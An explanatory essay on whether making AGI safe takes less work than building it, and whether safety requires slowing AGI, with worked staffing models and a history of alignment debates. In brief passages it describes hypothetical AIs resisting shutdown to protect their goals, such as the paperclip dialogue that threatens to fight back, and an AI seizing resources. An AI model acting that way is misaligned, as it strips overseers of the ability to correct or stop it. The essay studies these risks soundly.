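# Is making AI friendly easier than building general intelligence, and does AI safety require slowing AGI?

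## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some people who study it fear that an AGI with the wrong goals could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Those who share that fear have two broad options. They can bring more people into the work of making AGI safe, or they can try to slow the work on AGI itself. "Slowing" here means any deliberate reduction in pace, from fewer researchers to a full halt. Money and political goodwill are limited, so it matters which option the fear justifies.

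*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* is an essay about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute. Its author argues that work on AGI has to shut down if making AGI safe is very hard, but that people should mostly get on with the safety research if it is less hard. Intelligent and careful people hold each view with great confidence, which the author takes as a sign that researchers do not yet understand the subject well. The two groups' public messages also tend to cancel each other out. As a compromise, the author proposes pursuing both the shutdown and the safety research.

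According to one argument, making an AGI safe is simpler than building one, so adding more safety researchers would be enough and nobody needs to slow AGI development. If this is right, the compromise is unnecessary. To judge the argument, we first need to know what each task involves.

### Friendly AI, friendliness and alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, coined the term "Friendly AI". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introductory article, describes it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length treatment published a few weeks later, applies the term to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to all more advanced systems, however advanced. A safeguard therefore does not count if it works only because the AI is not very clever or believes something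 false, since it would fail as the system improved.

The term "friendly AI" describes how an AI behaves. A friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship, but it has to act in ways that people would recognise as friendly, whatever its job. If it runs a city's traffic, for example, it does what a friendly traffic controller would do.

"Friendly AI" therefore names a whole system, including its intelligence, which has caused much confusion. In *No basic AI drives*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant remarked that the conservative assumption is that AGI is easy and friendly AI is hard. Another replied that "friendly AI is harder than AGI" is trivially true if read literally. Building a friendly AGI requires both building an AGI and making it friendly.

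To get a comparison worth arguing about, one has to subtract. Take the ability to build an AGI as given. Whatever work then remains before the system's effects are reliably good for people is the friendliness problem. The capability problem is the work of making a system generally intelligent, whatever it aims at. Yudkowsky made the same subtraction in 2001, when he wrote that once someone has solved the problem of building AI at all, making it friendly is a matter of architecture, content and depth of understanding. The claim that the friendliness problem takes less work than the capability problem is the simplicity premise. ("Simpler" could also mean other things, such as needing less rare talent.)

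Most people now call the friendliness problem "alignment", or something close to it. The name began to change in 2014, when, as a contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls from MIRI's side, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the word to the institute. Russell spoke of the "value alignment problem". The contributor explains that MIRI dropped "value" so that nobody would mistake getting a machine to learn what people value for the whole problem. According to another answer to the same question, MIRI's first paper to use the term was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", also from 2014.

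According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Yudkowsky adopted the term "alignment" in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016, though Christiano still preferred "AI control" then. It spread widely only in 2018, when a regular newsletter and then a dedicated forum used it in their names. The old and new terms do not match exactly. Some writers use "alignment" narrowly, for a machine that tries to do what its operators want, whether or not the results are good. People are more likely to call the problem simple when they define it narrowly, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the premise.

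### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI that nobody has made friendly is dangerous.
2. Researchers must therefore solve the friendliness problem in time, which means no later than someone builds the first AGI.
3. The friendliness problem is simpler than the capability problem.
4. So more people working on friendliness will be enough, and slowing AGI work is unnecessary.

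In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known illustration of the first step. He imagines that people ask a superintelligent machine, one far beyond human ability, to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The goal its makers gave it was not hostile, but it left out nearly everything else they cared about.

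Part of the discussion in *No basic AI drives* is a long case against this first step. On that view, a machine will not improve itself without limit or take over the world unless somebody designs it to, because such behaviour is as complicated as friendliness and no more likely to arise by accident. The replies were that a machine given a goal but no instructions for reaching it picks one of the available routes, as a chess program does, and that staying in existence helps with almost any goal. These replies seem stronger on the general point, though they do not show how likely the disaster is. Someone who rejects the first step has little reason to want either more friendliness researchers or slower AGI, so the dispute over those two policies is mostly among people who accept that step.

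The second step of the argument is that AI must be made safe by the time the first AGI is built, because one bad system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A participant in the same discussion said that if one AGI takes over the world, it matters little that 999 others did not.

The conclusion depends on the third step. Without it, the argument includes only a danger and a deadline, and neither shows whether a bigger staff could meet the deadline. The conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer give a reason to believe it.

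If the simplicity premise is false, it also does not follow that AGI work must slow down. A bigger job can finish first if enough people work on it or if they start early, and a smaller one can finish last because hardly anyone worked on it. The case for slowing also requires that somebody be able to bring a slowdown about and that friendliness researchers make real use of the time gained, so a person can deny the third step and still think slowing is hopeless.

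### Changing the order of arrival

The argument is about whether researchers will solve the friendliness problem by the time someone builds the first AGI. Let T_F be the date of the solution and T_A the date of the first AGI. Friendliness arrives in time if T_F ≤ T_A. Adding people to friendliness work is meant to make T_F earlier, and slowing AGI is meant to make T_A later. If friendliness would otherwise come five years late, the gap could be closed by making T_F five years earlier, making T_A five years later, or making T_F two years earlier and T_A three years later.

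Bostrom gave this way of thinking its usual name, differential technological development. He defined it as trying to hold back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. He thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it, and very hard to enforce any ban completely. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, such as one on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal with something like a self-replicating robot that can live off the natural environment. He argued that people can still affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

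For example, in biotechnology he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. For molecular machines, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. In this scheme, an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral, except that it matters who makes it.

The practice is far older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, as a possible early example. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, and helped cities under attack, to make aggression impractical.

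Bostrom applied the idea in 2002 and counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive molecular machines and adequate defences against them. He thought superintelligence had dangers of its own, but that people would have to face them at some point and that getting molecular machines first would do little to reduce those dangers. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning in 2001 to argue that friendly AI was the best challenge to confront first.

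Bostrom was ordering AI relative to other technologies, whereas the four-step argument orders two kinds of work within AI, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The two orderings can still conflict, because every year spent waiting for friendliness is also a year of exposure to other dangers that an AGI might have helped with. People who think those dangers are large will want friendliness to catch up by some means other than waiting, while those who think they are small will not mind the wait.

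### Where the simplicity premise comes from

People who rely on the simplicity premise usually assume it without saying so. The earliest explicit statement appears to be in Yudkowsky's book-length treatment of 2001. He expected that even a project moving at full speed would spend fewer programmer-hours on friendliness than on the rest of the AI "by at least an order of magnitude", because friendliness required little work compared with creating a general intelligence. This was a prediction of his own theory, and he had no data to test it.

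The claim covers only the hours programmers need to implement a friendly design and fill it with content. Just before making it, Yudkowsky allows that friendly AI may require great depth of understanding, even compared with AI itself. Elsewhere he lists the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of friendliness separately from the intelligence needed to apply one. Applying such a theory could take very few hours even if inventing it took decades. If invention is the bottleneck, the tenfold difference is very weak evidence about whether friendliness will arrive in time.

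The premise also depended on how much computing power was available. In March 2001 a single chip did about a billion operations a second, and that figure doubled every couple of years. Yudkowsky argued that faster computers lower the intelligence needed to build an AI, because raw power can substitute for insight, but don't lower the intelligence needed to invent a theory of friendliness. He thought that with the computers of 2001, building AI took more genius than making it friendly, but that enough further growth in computing power would reverse the order. Given a vast surplus of it, developers could breed AI systems by directed evolution instead of designing them. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing under those conditions,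 "but not a hundred". So the premise, as its earliest known advocate stated it, held only below some level of computing power, and applying it to a later decade requires checking whether computers have passed that level.

Yudkowsky also used the premise somewhat differently from the four-step argument, to make a point about competition: if friendliness takes so little extra effort, a careless project gains no great lead by leaving it out. He too rejected slowing AGI, but for other reasons. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. He thought it impossible to give up the technology altogether, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. Even if the United States and most other countries agreed to do so, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach first of the countries that had not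 agreed, then of smaller factions, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that supporters of the policy try it on nuclear weapons first.

"Slowing will not work" and "slowing is unnecessary" are different claims that need different evidence. The first would leave people only able to hope that friendliness can be solved before general intelligence is built, while the second means that it will be, provided enough people work on it. Yudkowsky's view of computing power strengthens the first claim, because if chips keep improving while AI research stands still, the delay itself makes the friendliness problem harder relative to the capability problem. That objection would not apply to a slowdown that also held back chips, which he thought even less likely.

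Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, was an early critic of Yudkowsky's dismissal of politics, calling it a fundamental error to overlook the political process in creating safe AI. He singled out the prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable, and Yudkowsky's trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. His objection does not challenge the simplicity premise, since someone could think friendliness is the smaller job and still want a law to make sure that somebody does it.

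The premise has spread mostly by repetition. *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the 2001 work, restates the claim that friendliness should take little effort compared with AI in general, along with the warning about computing power, but offers no new evidence for either. The LessWrong participant who called it conservative to assume the reverse said they had no evidence. They thought friendly AI was the harder of the two but said they were not a specialist in either, and explained that they would rather make the safety margin far too large than slightly too small.

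## Step 1: Say what "simpler" means

The simplicity premise compares the work of making AI friendly with the work of building general intelligence. Some people who argue about it compare a whole friendly AGI with an AGI of any kind instead, and others predict which of the two will arrive first. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another, so a reader has to distinguish them before weighing the evidence.

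### Three claims that sound alike

The LessWrong participant who called "friendly AI is harder than AGI" trivially true went on to suggest two more interesting things the speaker might have meant. One concerned the relative difficulty of the two sub-problems, and the other concerned whether anyone is likely to have solved friendliness by the time AGI is solved. That leaves three ways to read a claim about which is easier:

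- The whole-system reading compares a friendly AGI with any AGI at all, which is what makes "harder" trivially true.
- The size reading compares the friendliness problem with the capability problem. Either could be the larger, and the simplicity premise is a claim of this kind.
- The timing reading asks whether researchers will finish the friendliness problem no later than somebody builds the first AGI.

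We can settle the whole-system comparison by logic alone, but the answer doesn't help with the other two. A house with wiring costs more than the same house without it, but that doesn't mean the wiring costs more than the rest of the house.

Confusing size with timing does more damage, because the four-step argument has a premise about size and needs a conclusion about timing. Some made-up numbers from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, are useful here. He offered them in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where FAI stands for Friendly AI. Dai supposed that an unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and a friendly one takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 unit a year on the second. (Even these figures are ambiguous. If the 2,000 units cover the whole friendly system, the friendliness part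 comes to 1,000 and the two problems are the same size.)

Dai thinks building friendly AI is much harder than building general intelligence. Suppose he is wrong, and the friendliness problem takes only 500 units, half as many as the capability problem. AGI still arrives after 100 years. By then the friendliness researchers have done 100 of their 500 units, and at the same rate they need another 400 years, even though the simplicity premise is true in this example.

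A small problem can also be solved late if work on it has to wait for other work to finish. The participant who separated the readings granted that friendliness might depend on part or all of AGI. If friendliness takes only a year to solve but nobody can start until an AGI exists, it will be solved a year after the first AGI, no matter how many people are ready to work on it.

How hard it is to make AI friendly is a separate question from whether someone can do it before anyone builds an AGI. People sometimes call friendliness hard because of that deadline, but the deadline depends on what other people are doing. A rival hiring more staff lowers the chance of solving the problem in time without making the problem any bigger.

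### Four ways to measure the work

If "simpler" refers to size, we still have to choose a unit. The obvious one is total researcher-years, and Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, given in programmer-hours, is a claim of this kind. Totals are easy to compare with the number of people available, but they leave out how much of the work people can do in parallel.

The answer can be different if "simpler" means taking less calendar time. In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely reason for failing to get a friendly AI was "total serial research depth", the length of the chain of results in which each depends on the one before. He thought developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces that different people can work on at once.

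Suppose the friendliness problem consists of ten steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one and takes five people two years. That makes 100 researcher-years and 20 calendar years. Suppose the capability problem takes 1,000 researcher-years, but 200 people can split it up and finish in five years. Friendliness is then a tenth of the work but takes four times as long. Hiring another thousand friendliness researchers would help little unless they could shorten the individual steps. So anyone who concludes that more staff would be enough needs a claim about how much of the work can be done in parallel, as well as how much work there is.

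The length of the chain is still a matter of opinion. The researcher Paul Christiano objected in the same discussion that Yudkowsky's position relied on a long list of claims, all of which had to be true. One was that the outcome depends mainly on whether somebody has a theoretical framework for keeping an AI's goals stable. If making AI friendly doesn't depend on a single deep theory, there is less reason to expect a long chain.

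Yudkowsky later made a claim with unusually precise terms. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computers. One is responsible and hurries where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky holds that the responsible project will normally need at least 50% or two years more serial time, whichever is less.

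This claim is compatible with the simplicity premise. If the careless project takes four years, the responsible one must take at least six for the claim to hold. The extra two years are half of four, so Yudkowsky could be right even if friendliness is the smaller part of the job. He allows that alignment might be easy in theory and still add 50% to the time in practice. But his claim does imply that the careless project finishes first if both start on the same day.

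A third measure is the insights still missing. Yudkowsky expected work on friendly AI to be "mathier and more insight-based" than work on unfriendly AI. Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), restates his reasoning as the claim that safety work depends more on insights that build on one another. That claim combines how many insights are needed with whether they must be found in order. Ten groups could find ten unrelated insights in the same year, while three insights that build on one another might take decades.

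Counting insights is also hard because nobody can list the ideas they haven't had. Arguing that the answer will be simple doesn't solve this problem. A three-digit lock combination is short, but a thief may still have to try a thousand of them. Likewise, a one-page theory of friendliness could take decades to find.

The last thing to measure is whether people can notice a mistake and correct it. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) imagined an overflow error, in which a number gets too large for the space a program has set aside for it. The error changes the value an AI places on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10^50. The program need not crash, and the AI might keep planning as competently as before, but with cheesecake as its goal.

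Another commenter asked why the developers couldn't roll the system back when something went wrong. They could if they noticed in time and still controlled the machine, but neither is certain with a system much cleverer than its operators. By contrast, when an attempt to make a machine intelligent fails, the developers usually have a machine that doesn't work, and they try again.

Two problems could therefore take the same number of hours and insights but differ greatly in how likely people are to solve them. Part of this difference eventually shows up in the other measures, because developers who can't learn by failing have to do more checking beforehand. Anyone who assumes ordinary trial and error when estimating the work will leave out this extra checking.

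### How friendly the system has to be

We can't use any of these measures to answer the question until we define success. The least demanding standard in common use is that an assistant does what its developers intend, which is roughly how TIME describes the work of DeepMind's AGI safety team. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led that team.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The genie knows, but doesn't care* sketched why this modest standard might be enough to reach a higher one. If an AI roughly cares about the intentions of its programmer or user, and does not immediately improve itself out of human reach, people could use it fairly safely to solve other problems, including how to control better AIs and how to build a fully friendly one. The commenter was guessing at other people's reasoning and said the guess might be unfair to them.

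A more demanding standard is a system that accepts correction. Such a system could have partly wrong values, provided that people can switch it off and repair it. But getting some of the values right does not ensure that a system will accept correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a dialogue with an AI that has learned which colours people prefer and little else about what they want. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When the humans say they will shut it down, it replies that this would prevent the paperclips and that it will fight back. The humans argue that a future run by humans would contain plenty of the right colour, so by its own values it should let them switch it off. Whether that argument works depends on how much this particular AI cares about colour compared with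 paperclips.

The highest standard is a superintelligence that people can trust with everything they value. A participant in *How much friendliness is enough*, another LessWrong discussion, insisted that the goal was always an agent that can be trusted to build the future on its own, not just an AI that doesn't kill you. The same discussion includes the concession that "don't get out of your box" is probably easier to formalize than what all of humanity wants. Two people can therefore give opposite answers about whether friendliness is simple and both be right, if one means an AI that stays in its box and the other means an AI that acts on humanity's values.

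Many people aim somewhere in between. In his talk *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) proposed that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical and well aligned with human values as a competent and highly ethical person. He added that developers should aim for more.

Different standards don't explain all of the disagreement, however. Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty rose even though he lowered his standard. In 2001, he expected full friendliness to take a tenth of the programmers' effort. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he counted alignment as solved if an AGI powerful enough to matter leaves any survivors. He considers even this too difficult for people to manage, though not impossible in principle.

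The system's capability matters too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay replying to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a safe AI need not have long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. Its author is most confident of this for AIs of intermediate ability, which he thinks could help with safety research. He sees these AIs as the most direct responsibility of human alignment researchers. Someone could agree with him about them without taking any position on superintelligence.

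The standard for "friendly" has to be high enough to remove the danger that the argument started from. A low standard makes the simplicity premise much easier to believe, but the participant who wanted an agent fit to build the future pointed out that a merely non-lethal AI does nothing to stop somebody else's unfriendly one. Anyone who settles for a modest assistant therefore has to explain what happens next, such as the plan to have the assistant help build its successor. Otherwise, the argument uses an easy task to show that friendliness is simple and a much harder one to show that everyone is safe.

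### What Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008

Legg and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, two years before Legg co-founded DeepMind. In the essay, Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 plans for AI and concluded that carrying them out would have been fatal. From then on, he would not proceed until he knew it was safe. He says he had already noticed the friendliness problem by 2001 but carried on because he did not really believe that the future could be lost. His tenfold forecast dates from that period.

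As Legg understood it, the new plan was to find an extremely robust solution to friendliness first, and only then build a powerful AGI. He objected that people who try to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss something important. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group working in this order would be unlikely to build one first.

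Yudkowsky replied to Legg that friendliness problems are AGI problems of a particular kind, in which large parts of the solution space are ruled out as unstable. In his view, "do the right thing" describes the whole AI, so it can't be a separate module. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall and said that a shortage of time doesn't change what counts as getting over it.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Legg quoted the remark about AGI problems and accepted it for the sake of argument, but wrote that it didn't change his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, and that it was attempting an even harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it was unlikely to finish first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

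Legg clearly has the stronger argument on timing. He had predicted that friendliness would be late, and Yudkowsky's reply gives no reason to expect otherwise and even supports the prediction. Suppose a thousand designs would produce a powerful AGI and ten of those would be friendly. A careless team can stop at the first design that works, while a careful team has to keep searching and also learn to tell the ten friendly designs from the other 990.

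Yudkowsky's reply does have force against the size reading. If he is right, a separate staff couldn't solve the friendliness problem while others build the AGI, even though one can still subtract the careless team's effort from the careful team's and call the difference the friendliness problem. He still held this view in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), where he said he knew of no technique for turning a powerful cognitive engine built out of arbitrary parts into a friendly AI. He thought one might exist but was not counting on it.

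The two also had different standards in mind. Legg told another commenter, Vladimir, that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine anyway, he would prefer one that would only probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He summed up his aim as maximising the safety of the first powerful AGI. One reply was that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of working counts as a design for friendly AI, though perhaps not a very good one, and that people should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely. By this standard, designs for friendly AI can have very different chances of working, and one with a 1% chance presumably takes far less work than one with a 99% chance.

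Legg turned his view into a proposal the following year, in a blog post that LessWrong discussed under the title *Funding safe AGI*. He thought that betting on a single, highly constrained project meant almost certain failure. He wanted a parent organisation to back several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress, while general ideas about safety developed in the background. Once one team began making serious progress, the effort would go into making its design as safe as possible. This plan works only if safety can still be improved at that late stage, which Yudkowsky doubted.

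The two men agreed, or at least did not dispute, that a friendly AGI takes longer to build than a careless one, and neither was defending the simplicity premise. But they drew opposite conclusions about what a worried researcher should do.

### Questions for any claim that friendliness is easier

1. Does "friendliness" mean the whole friendly AGI, or only the work that remains once people know how to build an AGI?
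2. Is the claim about the size of a problem or about a date? If it is about a date, how many people are working on each problem, and can the friendliness work start now?
3. What is the unit: researcher-years, calendar years or missing insights? Would doubling the staff halve the time?
4. If the developers make a mistake, will they notice, and will they still be able to correct it?
5. How friendly must the system be, how capable is it, and what chance of failure is acceptable? Would meeting that standard remove the danger?
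6. Which AGI is the comparison with: the easiest one that a careless team could build, or the kind that someone could make friendly?

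## Step 2: Work out what follows if the premise is true or false

Suppose "simpler" means requiring fewer researcher-years, and a system counts as friendly only if it removes the danger that the argument started from. The simplicity premise's policy implications still aren't obvious, but a small model with invented numbers shows most of them.

### Two projects

In the model, the friendliness problem needs *F* researcher-years of work and has *f* people working on it. The capability problem needs *A* researcher-years and has *a* people. Everybody does one useful researcher-year per year, and both groups start today. Friendliness then takes *F*/*f* years and AGI takes *A*/*a* years, so friendliness is in time when

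*F*/*f* ≤ *A*/*a*, which is the same as *F*/*A* ≤ *f*/*a*.

The difficulty ratio, *F*/*A*, is the work needed for friendliness divided by the work needed for AGI. The simplicity premise is that this ratio is below 1. The staffing ratio, *f*/*a*, is the size of the friendliness staff divided by the size of the AGI staff. The friendliness work is finished in time if the staffing ratio is at least as large as the difficulty ratio.

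Suppose AGI needs 30,000 researcher-years and 1,000 people are working on it, so it arrives in 30 years. Suppose also that 50 people are working on friendliness, a staffing ratio of 0.05. (These figures make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.) If nothing changes, the work on friendliness will be finished in time only if it needs 1,500 researcher-years or less.

Suppose friendliness needs 3,000 researcher-years in an easy case and 90,000 in a hard case. The easy case matches the tenfold difference that Yudkowsky forecast in 2001.

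| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed for friendliness (researcher-years) | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| Difficulty ratio | 0.1 | 3 |
| Years to friendliness with 50 people | 60 | 1,800 |
| People who must join friendliness | 50 | 2,950 |
| Or people who must leave AGI | 500 | about 983 |

In the easy case, adding 50 people would double the friendliness staff and let them finish in year 30. Alternatively, half the AGI researchers could leave, which would delay AGI until year 60. In the hard case, either the friendliness staff would have to grow to three times the size of the AGI field, or the AGI field would have to shrink to about 17 people.

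The two columns follow the same rule. To close the gap by hiring alone, *aF*/*A* − *f* people must join friendliness. To close it by slowing alone, *a* − *fA*/*F* people must leave AGI. The second number is *A*/*F* times the first, so one person joining friendliness closes the gap as much as *A*/*F* people leaving AGI, which is ten people in the easy case and a third of a person in the hard case.

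This is why the premise matters so much for policy. If it is true, adding one friendliness researcher helps more than persuading one AGI researcher to stop, and if it is false, persuading the AGI researcher helps more. The current size of either field doesn't change this.

The exchange rate compares numbers of researchers and leaves out what it costs to add or remove each one. Hiring a friendliness researcher takes a salary, while getting an AGI researcher to stop might take a law or a treaty. If removing one AGI researcher costs five times as much as adding one friendliness researcher, hiring is the cheaper way to close the gap as long as the difficulty ratio is below 5. So someone who thinks slowdowns are very expensive can prefer hiring even in the hard case, if there are 2,950 suitable people to hire.

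Each person who switches from AGI to friendliness research speeds up friendliness and slows down AGI. The number of switchers needed is 46 in the easy case and 738 in the hard case, which is about a quarter of the number of outside hires needed. With 738 switchers, both projects in the hard case finish in about 114 years.

### The next person to join

Most donors and researchers are deciding where one more person would help most, not whether to close the whole gap, and the premise matters less to that decision. One more friendliness researcher brings the solution forward by about *F*/*f*² years, which is 1.2 years in the easy case and 36 years in the hard case. One fewer AGI researcher delays AGI by about *A*/*a*² years, which is 0.03 years in both cases.

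So adding a friendliness researcher gains more time than removing an AGI researcher in both cases, because the friendliness field is so small. A 51st person makes it 2% faster, whereas losing one person makes the AGI field only 0.1% slower. The gain is largest when friendliness is hard, because a 2% speedup saves more years on a longer job.

The advantage shrinks as the friendliness field grows. In the hard case, the first 50 newcomers cut the time to friendliness from 1,800 years to 900, and the next 50 cut it only to 600. Once about 1,730 people work on friendliness, adding another gains no more time than one person leaving AGI, and friendliness still arrives about 22 years after AGI. Each departure from AGI matters more as that field shrinks. With 1,000 people in the field, losing one hardly delays AGI, but when only 100 remain, each departure delays it by about three years.

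If these are the only two choices, a donor who can pay ten salaries should therefore spend the money on friendliness in either case. But in the hard case, ten hires only reduce friendliness's delay from 1,770 years to 1,470. If the first AGI is fatal unless friendliness is solved before it arrives, those 300 years help only if somebody else closes the rest of the gap or the real difficulty is much lower than 90,000.

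### How long a halt would have to last

Since a departure replaces three newcomers in the hard case, stopping almost all AGI work looks like the efficient policy. But if only 50 people keep working on friendliness, the world has to wait 1,800 years for them to finish. With 3,000 people, it would take 30 years and AGI would not need to slow down at all. There are many combinations in between:

| People on AGI | People needed on friendliness (hard case) | Year in which both finish |
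|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 100 | 300 | 300 |
| about 17 | 50 | 1,800 |

Nobody has ever enforced a ban for close to 1,800 years. A ten-year halt is easier to imagine. If 30 years of AGI work at the present rate followed it, there would be 40 years to work on friendliness, and in the hard case the work would take 2,250 people. The halt would cut the number of hires needed by 750, to 2,200. In the easy case, it would cut the number from 50 to 25. Supporters of slowing who think friendliness is very hard therefore have a particular reason to want a big friendliness field, and its researchers have a particular reason to want more time if the field cannot grow fast enough.

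A slowdown must also spare friendliness work. If a funding crash halves both staffs, the ratio between them doesn't change. In the easy case, AGI then takes 60 years and friendliness 120, so friendliness arrives 60 years after AGI instead of 30. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. In its model, if the developers are alike, more expensive computing power promotes safety if and only if performance scales faster than safety as they put in more resources. Otherwise, a tax on chips could make AI more dangerous.

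Waiting has dangers too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI systems are already dangerous and become steadily more capable. In the model, safety research makes every later system less dangerous. If that research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only mean spending more months with dangerous systems, so neither competing labs nor a body acting for all of them would choose to do it.

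### What the simple model leaves out

In the two-project model, doubling the staff halves the time, but real research usually has diminishing returns. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that half of a lab's normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the power devoted to it. Under this assumption, multiplying safety's share of computing power by 20 makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

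If that curve applied to people, doubling the speed of friendliness research in the easy case would take nine times the staff, or 400 newcomers instead of 50. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of computing power. If the same relationship held for staff, halving the speed of AGI work would require 750 departures instead of 500. One newcomer would then have the same effect as just under two departures, rather than ten. In the hard case, hiring alone would require more than 700,000 people. Gan assumed these curves and did not estimate them from data, but they show that a difficulty ratio measured at today's staffing could make hiring look far more effective than it is.

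Some work must also happen in sequence. Suppose friendliness takes at least 40 years, however many people work on it. Then, even in the easy case, hiring alone would not be enough, and the AGI field would have to shrink to 750 people.

Gan's paper on risk ceilings includes a more detailed example of such a minimum. A regulator caps the monthly danger from AI and sets a deadline for each new level of capability. Without any safety research, the final system would exceed the cap about 57 times over, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. The regulator allows 30 months for all development. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can satisfy both limits. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity, though promises about safety and speed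 both depend on it.

The model also leaves out differences in talent. If newcomers to friendliness research are half as productive as the researchers already there, each one replaces five AGI researchers in the easy case instead of ten. If a hundred exceptional people do most of the work on AGI, losing any 500 of the others would hardly delay it.

The assumption most likely to fail is that people do all the research. Suppose AI systems make capability research ten times as fast and friendliness research twice as fast. In the easy case, AGI then arrives in 3 years, but the original 50 friendliness researchers need 30 years, so finishing in time would take 500. With the speed-ups reversed, AGI arrives in 15 years and the original 50 finish in 6. The result depends on which kind of research AI automates first. Capability research may have an advantage because test scores can often show whether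 a system has become more capable, while judging whether it has become safer may take something closer to philosophical skill. That advantage might disappear once AI systems can make such judgments well.

### The safety tax

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses a ratio very close to the difficulty ratio. Its "safety tax" is the investment a technology needs in safety divided by the investment in its capability, with both measured in dollars or researcher-months. A 10% tax means ten researcher-months on safety for every hundred on capability. By this measure, the 50 friendliness researchers and 1,000 AGI researchers amount to 5%, while the easy case requires 10% and the hard case 300%.

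In Cotton-Barratt's model, the required tax can change as the technology becomes more powerful. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, error-correcting codes let people send messages over noisy lines, and engineers can keep using them with little extra effort. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing because new systems give attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture, where researchers solve most of the difficulty but have to keep doing a little work.

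The two-project model treats friendliness as a fixed amount of work that can be finished. If friendliness is an ongoing problem, the work has no end date and has to keep up with each new system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of this ongoing problem. A developer's "safety range" is the level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its "capability frontier" is the level it has reached so far. The developer is safe only while its safety range stays above its frontier. Racing makes this harder because it leaves less time to study the systems at each level before the next ones replace them.

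Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to rise to a peak and then fall. A powerless technology needs almost no safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because researchers have already found out how to make it safe. In between, developers have to discover the precautions as well as carry them out. He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains afterwards. The world could easily manage a tax that never exceeds 0.1%, but a tax of 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. He thinks the peak for AI probably comes after the first AGI, when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

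A low difficulty ratio does not rule out the need for a slowdown at the end, because safety work may need far more people then than it does on average. Suppose that in the easy case 2,000 of the 3,000 researcher-years concern systems that exist only in the last three years before AGI, and that nobody can do this work in advance. The difficulty ratio is still 0.1, but finishing on time would take about 667 people in those three years rather than the average of 100. If only 100 were available, the AGI researchers would have to spread their last three years of work over 20 years.

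The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk and expects the curves to lie far apart for AI, because people have little idea how hard the safety problem is. He also concedes that his model leaves out the order in which work must happen, including the fact that some safety work can begin only at a certain level of capability.

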